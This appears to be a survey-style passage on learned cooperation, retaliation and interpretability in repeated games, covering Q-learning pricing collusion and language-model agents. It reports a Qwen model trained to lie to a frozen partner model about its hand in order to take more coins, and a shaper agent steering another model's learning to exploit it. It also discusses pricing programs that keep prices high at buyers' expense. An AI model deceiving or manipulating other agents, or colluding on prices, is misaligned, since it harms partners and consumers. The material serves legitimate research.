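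A trained memory-one strategy scored 2.901, and four numbers describe it after the opening move. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates 12% of the time after mutual defection. If the first letter of each outcome stands for the strategy's own move, as is usual, it cooperates 52% of the time after its opponent alone defected and never after it alone defected. Thus, if it once defected by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it would keep defecting for the rest of the match. A record of the two cooperating would not reveal this.

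These examples show that a strategy can do well in the dilemma and still be short enough to read. But Harper and colleagues' strategies evolved against a large pool of ready-made opponents, so we can't infer from them whether self-play would find anything as compact.

### Policies built on named concepts

A designer can also require a network to predict facts that people have named before it chooses an action. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) did this in a team game of tag. The defenders' network had to predict, among other things, whether an opponent was close enough to tag, which opponent to pursue, and which of three strategies the attackers were following. An expert supplied the correct answers during training and could overwrite a wrong prediction during play.

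In one version, the network chose its action from these concepts alone. In another, it also received information through a second channel, which makes the method usable when the list of concepts is incomplete. Zabounidis and colleagues expect the concepts to explain less as this channel gets wider, but left a full test for later work. The attackers followed fixed strategies and only the defenders learned, so the experiment involved neither self-play nor a social dilemma.

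Someone can also know which facts a policy uses without knowing its rule. Each of the 16 memory-one policies needs at most two concepts, whether the agent cooperated last round and whether its co-player did. Researchers have to change the values of these concepts and observe what the agent does to tell the policies apart.

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) intervenes on a network by overwriting a concept inside it and measuring how far performance falls. This distinguishes agents that coordinate from agents that act independently. In a game of capture the flag, he also used the method to identify one agent as a defender and its teammate as an attacker.

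Grupen also tested the method in at least one social dilemma, Clean Up, a river-cleaning game of the kind described earlier. Simple statistics on the interventions revealed a collision between two agents, but not the full chain of dependencies among the group. A graph fitted to the interventions then linked one agent's concept of the nearest pollution to its estimate of which way another agent was facing. Such a link helps show what the agent's behaviour depends on, but not whether the agent would stop cleaning if the others did.

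### Analysing the trained network directly

All these designs restrict the network or replace it with something simpler. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* for leaving the network intact and analysing it after training, because simpler designs may not scale to complex tasks with many agents. One method trains a basic classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether the co-player has ever defected. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent acts on it. Activation patching can test whether it does by copying internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the agent's action changes.

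Poupart and colleagues set out a research programme and report no experiments, so their paper isn't evidence that these methods work on agents in social dilemmas. They also warn that such methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that there are usually no known correct explanations to check them against. In Pong, for example, the analysis by Danesh and colleagues highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles at a decision point, which looks like sensible play, but the decision turned out not to matter.

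The repeated dilemma would be a good test for these methods because its simplest strategies are known exactly. For example, researchers could train a network to play Pavlov and check whether a method recovers Pavlov's rule, including its replies to defection.

### A simple rule on top of learned parts

Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid much of the problem by writing the strategy themselves and training only its components. They wanted an agent that is nice, provokable and forgiving, so it should cooperate first, respond to exploitation, and later return to cooperation. They train one pair of policies on the sum of both players' rewards and another pair on each player's own reward. The agent plays the cooperative policy and tracks how much its partner has gained in total by defecting. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k rounds, then resets the total and cooperates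 again.

The agent chooses k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained by defecting. With the payoffs used here and no discounting, the partner gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment is therefore enough if the loss has to be 1.5 times the gain, and two rounds are enough if it has to be three times the gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that under certain conditions, including exact estimates and no noise, even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating while the agent cooperates. In this game, their main condition on the payoffs is that γ is above 1/3, the same as for grim trigger.

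The agent was tested in two social dilemmas, the Coin Game and the altered version of Pong. It was compared with a grim version that permanently switches to the selfish policy as soon as its partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. The table gives the results for the Coin Game.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Loss from not defecting against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
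|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim version | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Constructed agent | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The grim version did no better than the selfish policy because it treats every unexpected move as a defection. The constructed agent instead estimates how much its partner gained from the move. If the partner takes a different but equally good route to a coin, the estimated gain is about zero and the agent keeps cooperating.

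The constructed agent also changed what its partner learned. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish learners in the Coin Game, each with a partner whose strategy stayed fixed. The learners learned to exploit the cooperative policy and took every coin they could when paired with the selfish one, but they learned to cooperate with the constructed agent. The written rule explains this result because it makes defection unprofitable. Lerer and Peysakhovich couldn't run the same experiment in Pong because the training method was unstable at the required settings.

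This approach explains an agent that people designed, so it doesn't help explain a strategy that self-play found. The agent's learned parts are also still neural networks. In addition, the rule works only if the agent can estimate its partner's gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered training a network to predict that gain directly, but found this difficult because the predictions have to be accurate even in situations that two cooperators never reach. Their agent instead simulates many continuations of the game whenever its partner makes an unexpected move, which takes a lot of computing time during play.

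## Is learned retaliation a real threat or a by-product of training?

An agent may cooperate until its partner defects, and then defect itself. This retaliation may be a threat that keeps the partner cooperating, or it may be an off-path reply that training never adjusted, with the partner cooperating for some other reason. Researchers have examined this question most closely in programs that set prices.

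### High prices as cooperation

Most of the experiments use the same simulated market or a close relative of it. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. Buyers favour the cheaper product, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. At a price of 1.473, neither seller gains by changing only its own price. At 1.925, their joint profit is highest. If these were the only two prices, the market's demand formula would give the following profits per period, with the row seller's first:

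| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price, which hurts buyers. About 94% of them buy at the low price and 73% at the high one, and those who still buy pay more.

Economists generally call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic collusion*). Whether the retaliation is real therefore determines whether two pricing programs are colluding or just pricing badly.

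### The forced price cut

In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the same four economists had pairs of Q-learners set prices in this market. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so it had 225 situations to distinguish and 3,375 values to estimate. The discount factor was 0.95, and exploration faded to zero during training. Prices settled well above the competitive level.

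The experimenters then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and after a few periods both returned to their old prices. The experimenters interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, much like Pavlov's response to a defection.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of agents and got the same response. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.775 to the competitive level. In 1,006 pairs, both agents returned to their earlier pattern of prices. The response is therefore well established, but its effect is disputed.

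### What a deterrent has to do

A threat deters a partner only if the partner loses at least as much from the punishment as it gains by deviating, and the punisher does at least as well by punishing as by ignoring the deviation. If punishing leaves the punisher worse off, a punisher that keeps learning will eventually forgive, as patient tit-for-tat players do. Two Pavlov players meet both conditions if the discount factor γ is high enough.

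Retaliation can be a by-product of training and still be a real threat, because neither condition depends on where the punishment came from. In Bertrand and colleagues' proof that Q-learners can reach Pavlov, the retaliation is left over from the initial Q-table, but it would still make a defection unprofitable.

The first condition must hold for every deviation, including long ones. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 4, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent responds to a defection by defecting for one round. It then cooperates for three rounds, whatever its partner does, before it responds to defections again. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gets 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 3. But a partner that always defects gets 4, 1, 4, 4 and 4 in every five rounds, an average of 3.4, which is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

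Someone who tested only the single defection would conclude that the threat works. Testing single departures from a strategy is enough in theory, but only if one tests them after every possible history. Here the profitable departures come in the three free rounds, which two cooperators never reach.

### High prices without any threat

Some agents cooperate even though they cannot threaten retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied Q-learners without memory, which keep one estimate of the value of cooperating and one of the value of defecting. In a prisoner's dilemma, these agents can settle into a repeating cycle in which they cooperate most of the time.

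While both agents cooperate, one occasionally tries defecting and gets a high reward, so its estimate of the reward for defecting rises until it exceeds its estimate for cooperating. That agent switches to defecting, and the other soon follows. Both now get low rewards, and because they defect in nearly every round, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for it stay close to what they were when both cooperated. Both agents soon rate cooperating higher again and switch back at almost the same time.

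Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents' estimation errors become correlated even though each agent experiments independently. Coupling requires exploration to be rare enough for old estimates to last. An exploring agent picks at random between both actions, so it plays its lower-rated action half as often as it explores. At one setting, their game has the same payoffs as the one used here, apart from scale. According to their formulas, two agents with identical estimates can couple at that setting if they explore less than 42% of the time. If they explore 10% of the time and start in the right region, they rate cooperation above defection 97% of the time. Coupling disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed, including those for actions they didn't take.

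The agents also have to return to the high price at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two memoryless agents change their prices simultaneously for 100,000 updates, then at separate random times. An agent that returned to the high price then met a rival still charging the low one, and the pair ended up defecting most of the time.

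Too little exploration can keep prices high in a simpler way, because an agent that has rarely tried a lower price may have a poor estimate of what it would earn. Firms may have no reason to fix this. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets two firms each choose how much their memoryless Q-learners explore. In simulations, the agent that explored more learned sooner that defecting was profitable, and gained at its rival's expense until the rival learned this too. This led firms to explore more than was good for their joint profit. But Conjeaud proves that both firms still earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium of this choice.

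Starting values also affect prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that Q-learners charged well above cost when their estimates of every price's payoff started very high, even if the agents had no memory or cared only about the current period. Such an agent tries each price until experience has lowered the estimate for that price. It may never retry a low price that did badly because the rival was also trying low prices.

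### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call high prices spurious collusion when the agents are missing a chance to earn more. Collusion is genuine if the agents avoid cutting prices because the others would retaliate.

To separate learned retaliation from a by-product of training, Asker and colleagues simulated a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2. Agents with optimistic starting values and no memory charged well above cost. Agents with neutral starting values that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) reports that the optimistic agents also came closer to competitive prices once they explored at random.

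The contrast remained when the agents could remember the last period's prices. Optimistic agents charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero, when no future punishment could matter to them. Randomly exploring agents priced competitively at low discount factors and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits at high ones. They also responded to a forced price cut in the familiar way, lowering their prices and then raising them back.

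The 2020 agents had neutral starting values and explored at random, so optimism can't explain their high prices. Coupling is also unlikely to explain them, because agents of the same kind compete if they have no memory. But the effect of the discount factor is weaker evidence for a working threat. It shows that an agent's estimates of future profit influence its price, but those estimates may be wrong. An agent could keep its price high because it overestimates how much profit it would lose by cutting it.

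### Testing the threat on frozen agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this by switching off learning in all 1,024 pairs and examining the finished policies. They conclude that the policies contain no punishment mechanism. Some of their tests support this much more strongly than others.

They first forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to their earlier prices, just as after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response. Cutting a price is an odd way to punish a price increase, but it could still be a punishment. Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes every departure from the expected path, though they too find it puzzling that agents learn this by trial and error.

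The second test paired each agent with a hand-coded grim-trigger strategy that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and set off permanent punishment. An agent with a working punishment rule could also fail this test if it had learned to expect other prices and treated the new partner's price as a deviation.

A third test compared each agent's responses with the price that would earn the most in a single period against the rival's last price. The two were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. This is little evidence for or against deterrence, because an agent punishing its rival doesn't have to choose the most profitable price for the current period.

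Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give most weight to the return to high prices. Two frozen agents always respond to the same situation in the same way, so they must eventually repeat themselves. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, play settled into the same pattern from all 225 situations, so these pairs were bound to return to their old prices after any disturbance. Pairs with random tables also returned in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though they took almost three times as long.

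The drop and return is therefore not enough to identify a threat. There may still be one, because two Pavlov players also end up cooperating from all four of their situations, and their punishment can still be a real deterrent. The remaining test of the policies was a control, which showed that the agents' memory was large enough for a punishment rule, since hand-written ones fitted into the same table.

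Agents also lost most of their cooperation when paired with agents they had not trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, and pairs assembled from different runs averaged 0.13. The 2020 experiment had included a similar test in which the agents kept learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, profit gains in that test fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Retaliation that depends so heavily on one partner could still deter that partner, but it is not a general policy of punishing price cuts.

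### The deviation that pays

Retaliation works as a deterrent if an agent cannot earn more by deviating. By this test, it worked in 92% of pairs, where a one-period undercut was unprofitable. On average, the deviating agent gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed each agent's best plan against its frozen partner, allowing for all of the partner's reactions. Following this plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have earned more, so those pairs fail the first condition for a deterrent.

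This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reported that about half of its pairs were in equilibrium and that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not choosing the best action. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because the 2020 calculation changes a single action in situations that normal play reaches, while theirs allows a long plan that leads outside those situations. The partner with three free rounds in the example above would pass the 2020 check and fail theirs for the same reason.

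Some of the 17.5% gain may come from stopping training too early. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main population for a fixed two million steps, with a restart every 10,000. When they trained five more pairs until their policies were stable, as in 2020, the average gain was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but all five passed the one-period test again. The calculation also assumes that the partner never adapts, whereas a partner that was still learning might eventually stop the exploitation. These results come from Q-tables in one market and may not carry over to neural networks.

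More recent evidence for genuine collusion is inconclusive because it relies on the weaker, one-period test. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that pricing algorithms can learn to collude within 50,000 periods, and that in 36% of simulations their punishments make one-period deviations unprofitable. Frick concludes that the high prices in those simulations are mutual best responses. But 92% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs passed a one-period test, and nearly all of them still had a profitable longer deviation.

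Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the agents didn't find these plans because exploration fades before they have tried them, so the beliefs that keep prices high are never corrected. But less testing can also lower prices. When the researchers gave the agents 200 prices to choose from and the same amount of training, the agents tested each estimate far less, and the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. The agents seem to need some exploration to coordinate.

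### Taking the retaliation away

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, start from the opposite view. They assume, as they say the 2020 results suggest, that the learned policies are simple penal codes. This is the economist Dilip Abreu's term for strategies whose punishments meet both conditions for a deterrent after every possible history. The profitable plans in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs count against this assumption, since a penal code leaves no profitable deviation.

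Their intervention is informative even if the assumption is wrong. It lowers an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's behavior depends on whether its rival has cut its price. It also adds invented experiences to the agent's training, five in every 100 steps, in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate.

Without any intervention, the agents earned 88% of the possible gain over competitive profits. The penalty alone, at a strength of 0.2, removed only part of this gain, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. Together they reduced it to 0.3% of the possible gain.

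The invented experiences had a large effect only when the penalty also discouraged retaliation, which is evidence that retaliation helps keep prices high. If prices stayed high only because no agent had ever tried to undercut, experiences in which undercutting is profitable should have lowered them even without the penalty. This result fits the finding that retaliation defeats a simple undercut, the kind of deviation the invented experiences contained. But five invented experiences in 100 steps may also have been too few to make a difference without the penalty.

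It is less clear how much of the high price depends on retaliation. When Sivachandran and Paleja set the penalty to 0.5 and forced an agent to cut its price, its rival didn't respond, so the retaliation was gone. But the comparison of the two parts used a penalty of 0.2, and some retaliation may have survived at that level. They prove that a large enough penalty rules out collusion sustained by punishment, but in their market the theorem requires a penalty of at least about 1, and the experiments used 0.5 or less.

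Conjeaud and colleagues instead changed when agents with memory updated their prices. If each agent could see its rival's current price, profits stayed high even when the two never updated together. If each agent saw only its rival's average price since its own last update, collusion was fragile and mostly required simultaneous updates.

Coupling can't easily explain the high prices in the first case, because it depends on agents switching together. Conjeaud and colleagues also found that these agents, unlike untrained ones, responded to price cuts with a consistent pattern of punishment and return. But the study had only ten training runs per setting, and either a working threat or an inevitable return could produce this pattern.

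### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens to high prices under five tests.

| Test | Coupled estimation errors | Better deviations that agents never tried | A working threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agents' memory | Prices stay high | Prices may stay high | Prices fall |
| Let agents update at different times | Prices fall | No clear prediction | Prices can stay high if agents see current prices |
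| Compute the best deviation from a frozen partner | It pays | It pays | It doesn't pay |
| Stop the agents from retaliating and let them keep learning | No change | Little change | Prices fall |
| Give an agent experience of its best deviation and let it keep learning | Prices recover in the next cycle | Prices fall | Prices recover |

For Q-learners that explore at random and remember the last prices, the first two tests are evidence against coupling, and the third is evidence against a complete deterrent. The results best fit a mixed explanation in which retaliation protects high prices from simple undercuts but not from longer plans, and the agents never find those plans.

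The last test would show whether high prices depend on that ignorance. An experimenter could make one agent in a trained pair follow its most profitable plan for a few thousand periods while it updates its estimates, then let both agents choose freely. If the agent stuck with the plan and prices stayed low, the original retaliation was not enough to keep prices high. If the partner learned to punish the plan and prices recovered, the pair would have learned a stronger deterrent than it had after training. The experimenter would then have to compute the best deviation again, because some other deviation might be profitable despite the new punishment.

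## Do language-model agents fail in the same way, and does their reasoning explain why?

The learners described so far began with arbitrary policies or estimates and had no information about the game beyond the rewards they received. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text, and its training data probably includes many descriptions of tit-for-tat. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and treat people well. It can also write out its reasoning before it acts, which might supply the explanation that a Q-table or a small network doesn't.

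Some researchers only describe the game to a language model in a prompt and record its choices, without changing its parameters. Others train the model on the game, using its rewards to update its parameters. Only training can test whether the model's initial cooperation survives the learning rules that fail to produce reliable cooperation in other agents.

### What models do before any training on the game

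Prompted models often cooperate with copies of themselves, but this can be a default that depends little on the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested Qwen3-235B and four commercial models (Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). Six copies of one model each got 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe could destroy everyone's remaining units, with a probability that the experimenters varied. If the players contribute equally to reach 120, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the risk is 10%, each keeps 36 on average, so the group does better by accepting the risk.

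Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying achieved nothing. More neutral wording didn't change this, although most models paid less at zero risk once the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments barely changed. A model's correct answer about a game is therefore weak evidence of how it will play.

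A single game isn't reliable evidence of how a language-model agent will play. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025), the model Mixtral 8x7B played the repeated dilemma many times from the same prompt, with its output randomness set low. Even when the co-player never defected, the model defected more than 60% of the time in some games and almost never in others.

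### Self-play training removes the initial cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by self-play, with one model playing both seats of a ten-round game. They ran games in groups that shared the same chance events, and compared each agent's return from a given turn onwards with the average of the other games in its group. If the return was above average, the update made the text the agent wrote in that turn more probable. They scored each seat's text only by that seat's own return, so the model was a naive learner even though it was playing itself.

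The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt labelled the actions A and B and never named the game, which made it harder for the models to rely on descriptions of it in their training data. All the models began with average rewards above the level of mutual defection, then drifted down to it. In two harder games about dividing items, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before they settled into it. The Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play.

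The fixed length of ten rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they randomised the length. As with small networks, the more likely cause is that the update ignores how the agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. A friendly starting policy helps only if its cooperation depends strongly enough on the partner's. Piche and colleagues' training curves show average rewards, not how the models responded to cooperation and defection, so we can't tell from them whether the models lacked reciprocity from the start or lost it during training.

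### Honest messages and greedy claims

In Trust-and-Split, one of the harder games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Both send a message, then claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. The players see both hands and both claims before the next round.

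The players earn most if they report their hands truthfully and the player with the losing hand claims nothing. The table shows the average payoffs per round under these rules, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner yields with a losing hand | Partner always claims all ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield with a losing hand** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Always claim all ten** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

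Naive learning ended in mutual greed, even though this game is an easy prisoner's dilemma. Being greedy gains a player only 2.5 a round, while mutual greed lowers each player's payoff by 22.5. By the earlier calculation for reactive policies, yielding is worthwhile if the partner's reciprocity is a little above 0.1, compared with 1/3 in the usual game.

The trained agents told each other truthfully which hand they held and then claimed every coin. The learning rule offers an explanation. A message affects the sender's payoff only if it changes the other player's claim. Once both players claim ten coins whatever message they receive, lying gains nothing, so training no longer discourages telling the truth. On this reading, the honesty is left over from the model's earlier training, much like the unused replies in a Q-learner's table.

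Another experiment by Piche and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that did respond to messages. The Qwen model learned to lie. In some rounds it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and told its partner to ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one example, its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the message was false.

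The learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 updates. It learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150, though Piche and colleagues could afford only one run of that experiment. Both models used low reasoning effort, so the experiments didn't test whether longer reasoning would have protected them.

### Building reciprocity into the update

Piche and colleagues' remedy is Advantage Alignment, which earlier researchers developed for small networks. An advantage measures how much better things went for a player than expected. If A is the agent's advantage in each round and B is its partner's, the update credits the agent's action in round t with

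A_t + βγ B_t (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

where β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, the update favours actions that help the partner, and if it has done badly, the update favours actions that hurt the partner.

For example, Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the dilemma. Suppose the partner has just defected, leaving the agent with an advantage of −2, and that cooperating now would give the partner an advantage of 1 while defecting would give it −1. The added term is then −0.81 for cooperating and +0.81 for defecting. If the agent's last advantage had been +2, the signs would be reversed. Unlike a naive update, this update rewards making cooperation depend on what the partner did.

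Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with eight runs per game. In Trust-and-Split, they compared the resulting agents with greedy agents produced by naive training and with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared rewards | Shared rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
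| Shared rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained on shared rewards scored almost perfectly with each other but had no defence against greedy partners. The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. They averaged 41.6 out of a possible 50 with each other, but two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which means the other six averaged about 46. In those two runs, the model's text also deteriorated and often broke the required format, so part of the failure was technical.

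A new learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split learned to cooperate with it. This is much better evidence of a working deterrent than a forced defection would be, because the learner could search for longer plans to exploit the agent, although it may have missed some. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat required no training, but the model reciprocated reliably only in the prisoner's dilemma.

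In half of the training games, the agent's partner was an older version of itself. When the agent trained only against its current version, the average in the other division game fell from 111 to 83, the level of greedy play. But without the added term, agents that trained with older versions still earned exactly the mutual-defection payoff of 1 in all three runs of the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues had obtained cooperation from varied partners alone, but their partners were random memory-one policies, which probably differ from each other much more than successive versions of one model do.

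The method needs both agents' rewards during training, which is impractical if they belong to competing developers. It may also be hard to reproduce. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all three runs ended in malformed text. Lee and colleagues had already failed to reproduce the small-network version.

### One language model shaping another

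A partner that anticipates how a language model learns can hurt it much more than a greedy copy can. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used here. The players answered with a single token, C or D. A naive learner's prompt contained only the rules and the previous round's moves so, despite the model's size, its strategy comes down to five probabilities, apart from a few invalid answers. A researcher could obtain them with five prompts.

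Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of them with a shaper, which learned using a version of the model-free methods described earlier. The naive learner updated after every game of 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after five games, using its total reward from all of them. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

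After training, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10. Given the payoffs, these averages imply that the partner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 a round by always defecting. A Press–Dyson extortioner with a fixed strategy always leaves its partner at least that much, so the shaper must have relied on changing its behaviour during training. It cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation.

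The partner may have failed to recover because it had almost stopped trying defection. At these rates it defects about once in 400 rounds, and it learns from 100 rounds at a time, so most of its updates include no defections. The payoffs come from test games played after learning had stopped, so they don't show whether the partner would eventually have recovered.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within each game, and the pair still ended up in mutual defection, so extra information alone doesn't explain the exploitation. The shaper succeeded against partners that began by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. However, the researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different partners, which makes this result less robust than it sounds.

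Shaping can also help the partner. When the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive learner, whose payoffs were unchanged, earned 2.86. But the shaper no longer faced a dilemma, because cooperating was now its best reply to a cooperator. The shapers trained only with naive learners, as M-FOS and SHAPER had before they did so badly against each other.

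### Following a model's reasoning sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it chooses, which none of these training results explains. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and prompted it without training it further. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random play, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included up to ten past rounds and stated a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

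In their first method, the researchers interrupt the model's reasoning after every sentence and ask it two multiple-choice questions: which type of opponent it faces, and whether it will cooperate or defect. They record the probability of each possible answer to track how what they call the model's belief, and its action, change as the reasoning proceeds.

The second method deletes one sentence and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for the words in each later sentence. Because nearby sentences affect each other more, Tirapongprasert and colleagues counted two sentences as linked only if the change was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart.

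The third looks at the network's intermediate layers, where the model's activity doesn't yet correspond to a choice of word. A technique called the Jacobian lens estimates how activity in a layer affects the words the model will produce, now or later. It gives a ranked list of words for each layer at each point in the text, including words the model never writes.

In one game, the model was choosing its move for round 14 against an opponent that had always cooperated. It restated the prompt for about ten sentences. It then noted that the opponent had been cooperating consistently, and the probability it gave to the opponent's strategy being "always cooperate" began to rise. It checked the record several times, and its belief settled about halfway through the text. Within about five more sentences, it had switched to defecting, which earns the most against such an opponent.

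This order was typical. Against all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. The difference was largest for the two opponents that were easiest to identify, always cooperate and always defect. This is evidence about timing, and something else could still drive both beliefs and actions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the beliefs as guiding the decision without being its only cause.

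### Why more reasoning hurt against tit-for-tat

The model identified tit-for-tat in only about half of the rounds. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong type, it had produced the right one earlier in its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model abandons correct answers as it continues reasoning. In one round, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 1 until the model returned to one of its own earlier defections, and a few sentences later the probability had fallen sharply.

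The percentage alone is weaker evidence than it seems. With five answers to choose from, at least one of 13 random guesses would be right 94.5% of the time, and the published examples run to dozens of sentences. The readings aren't independent random guesses, but some of the earlier correct answers may have been brief fluctuations. A useful comparison would be how often tit-for-tat briefly ranks first when the opponent is actually another type.

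Comparing the model's answers before and after reasoning raises another doubt. The table's probabilities of defecting are calculated from Tirapongprasert and colleagues' figures for how likely the model was to choose the best reply.

| Opponent | Best reply | Identified before reasoning | Identified after | Would defect before reasoning | Would defect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
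| Always defect | Defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% | 51% | 29% | 65% |

Reasoning made defection much more likely against all four opponents in the table. (The table omits grim trigger because the best reply to it depends on whether the model has already defected.) In the first three rows, defecting is the best reply, so the change looks like better play. Against tit-for-tat, the model became no worse at identifying its opponent, but its probability of defecting more than doubled, so misidentifying the opponent can't fully explain the change. Some of the apparent skill against the other opponents may therefore be a general shift towards defection.

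The model's beliefs still affected its play. In rounds where it correctly identified tit-for-tat, it learned to return cooperation. Its errors also reinforced themselves, because its own defections removed the evidence it needed to identify the opponent. After a long run of mutual defection, the ten visible rounds look the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat, always defects or is a grim-trigger player that has already been provoked. Unbroken cooperation similarly hides how two agents would retaliate.

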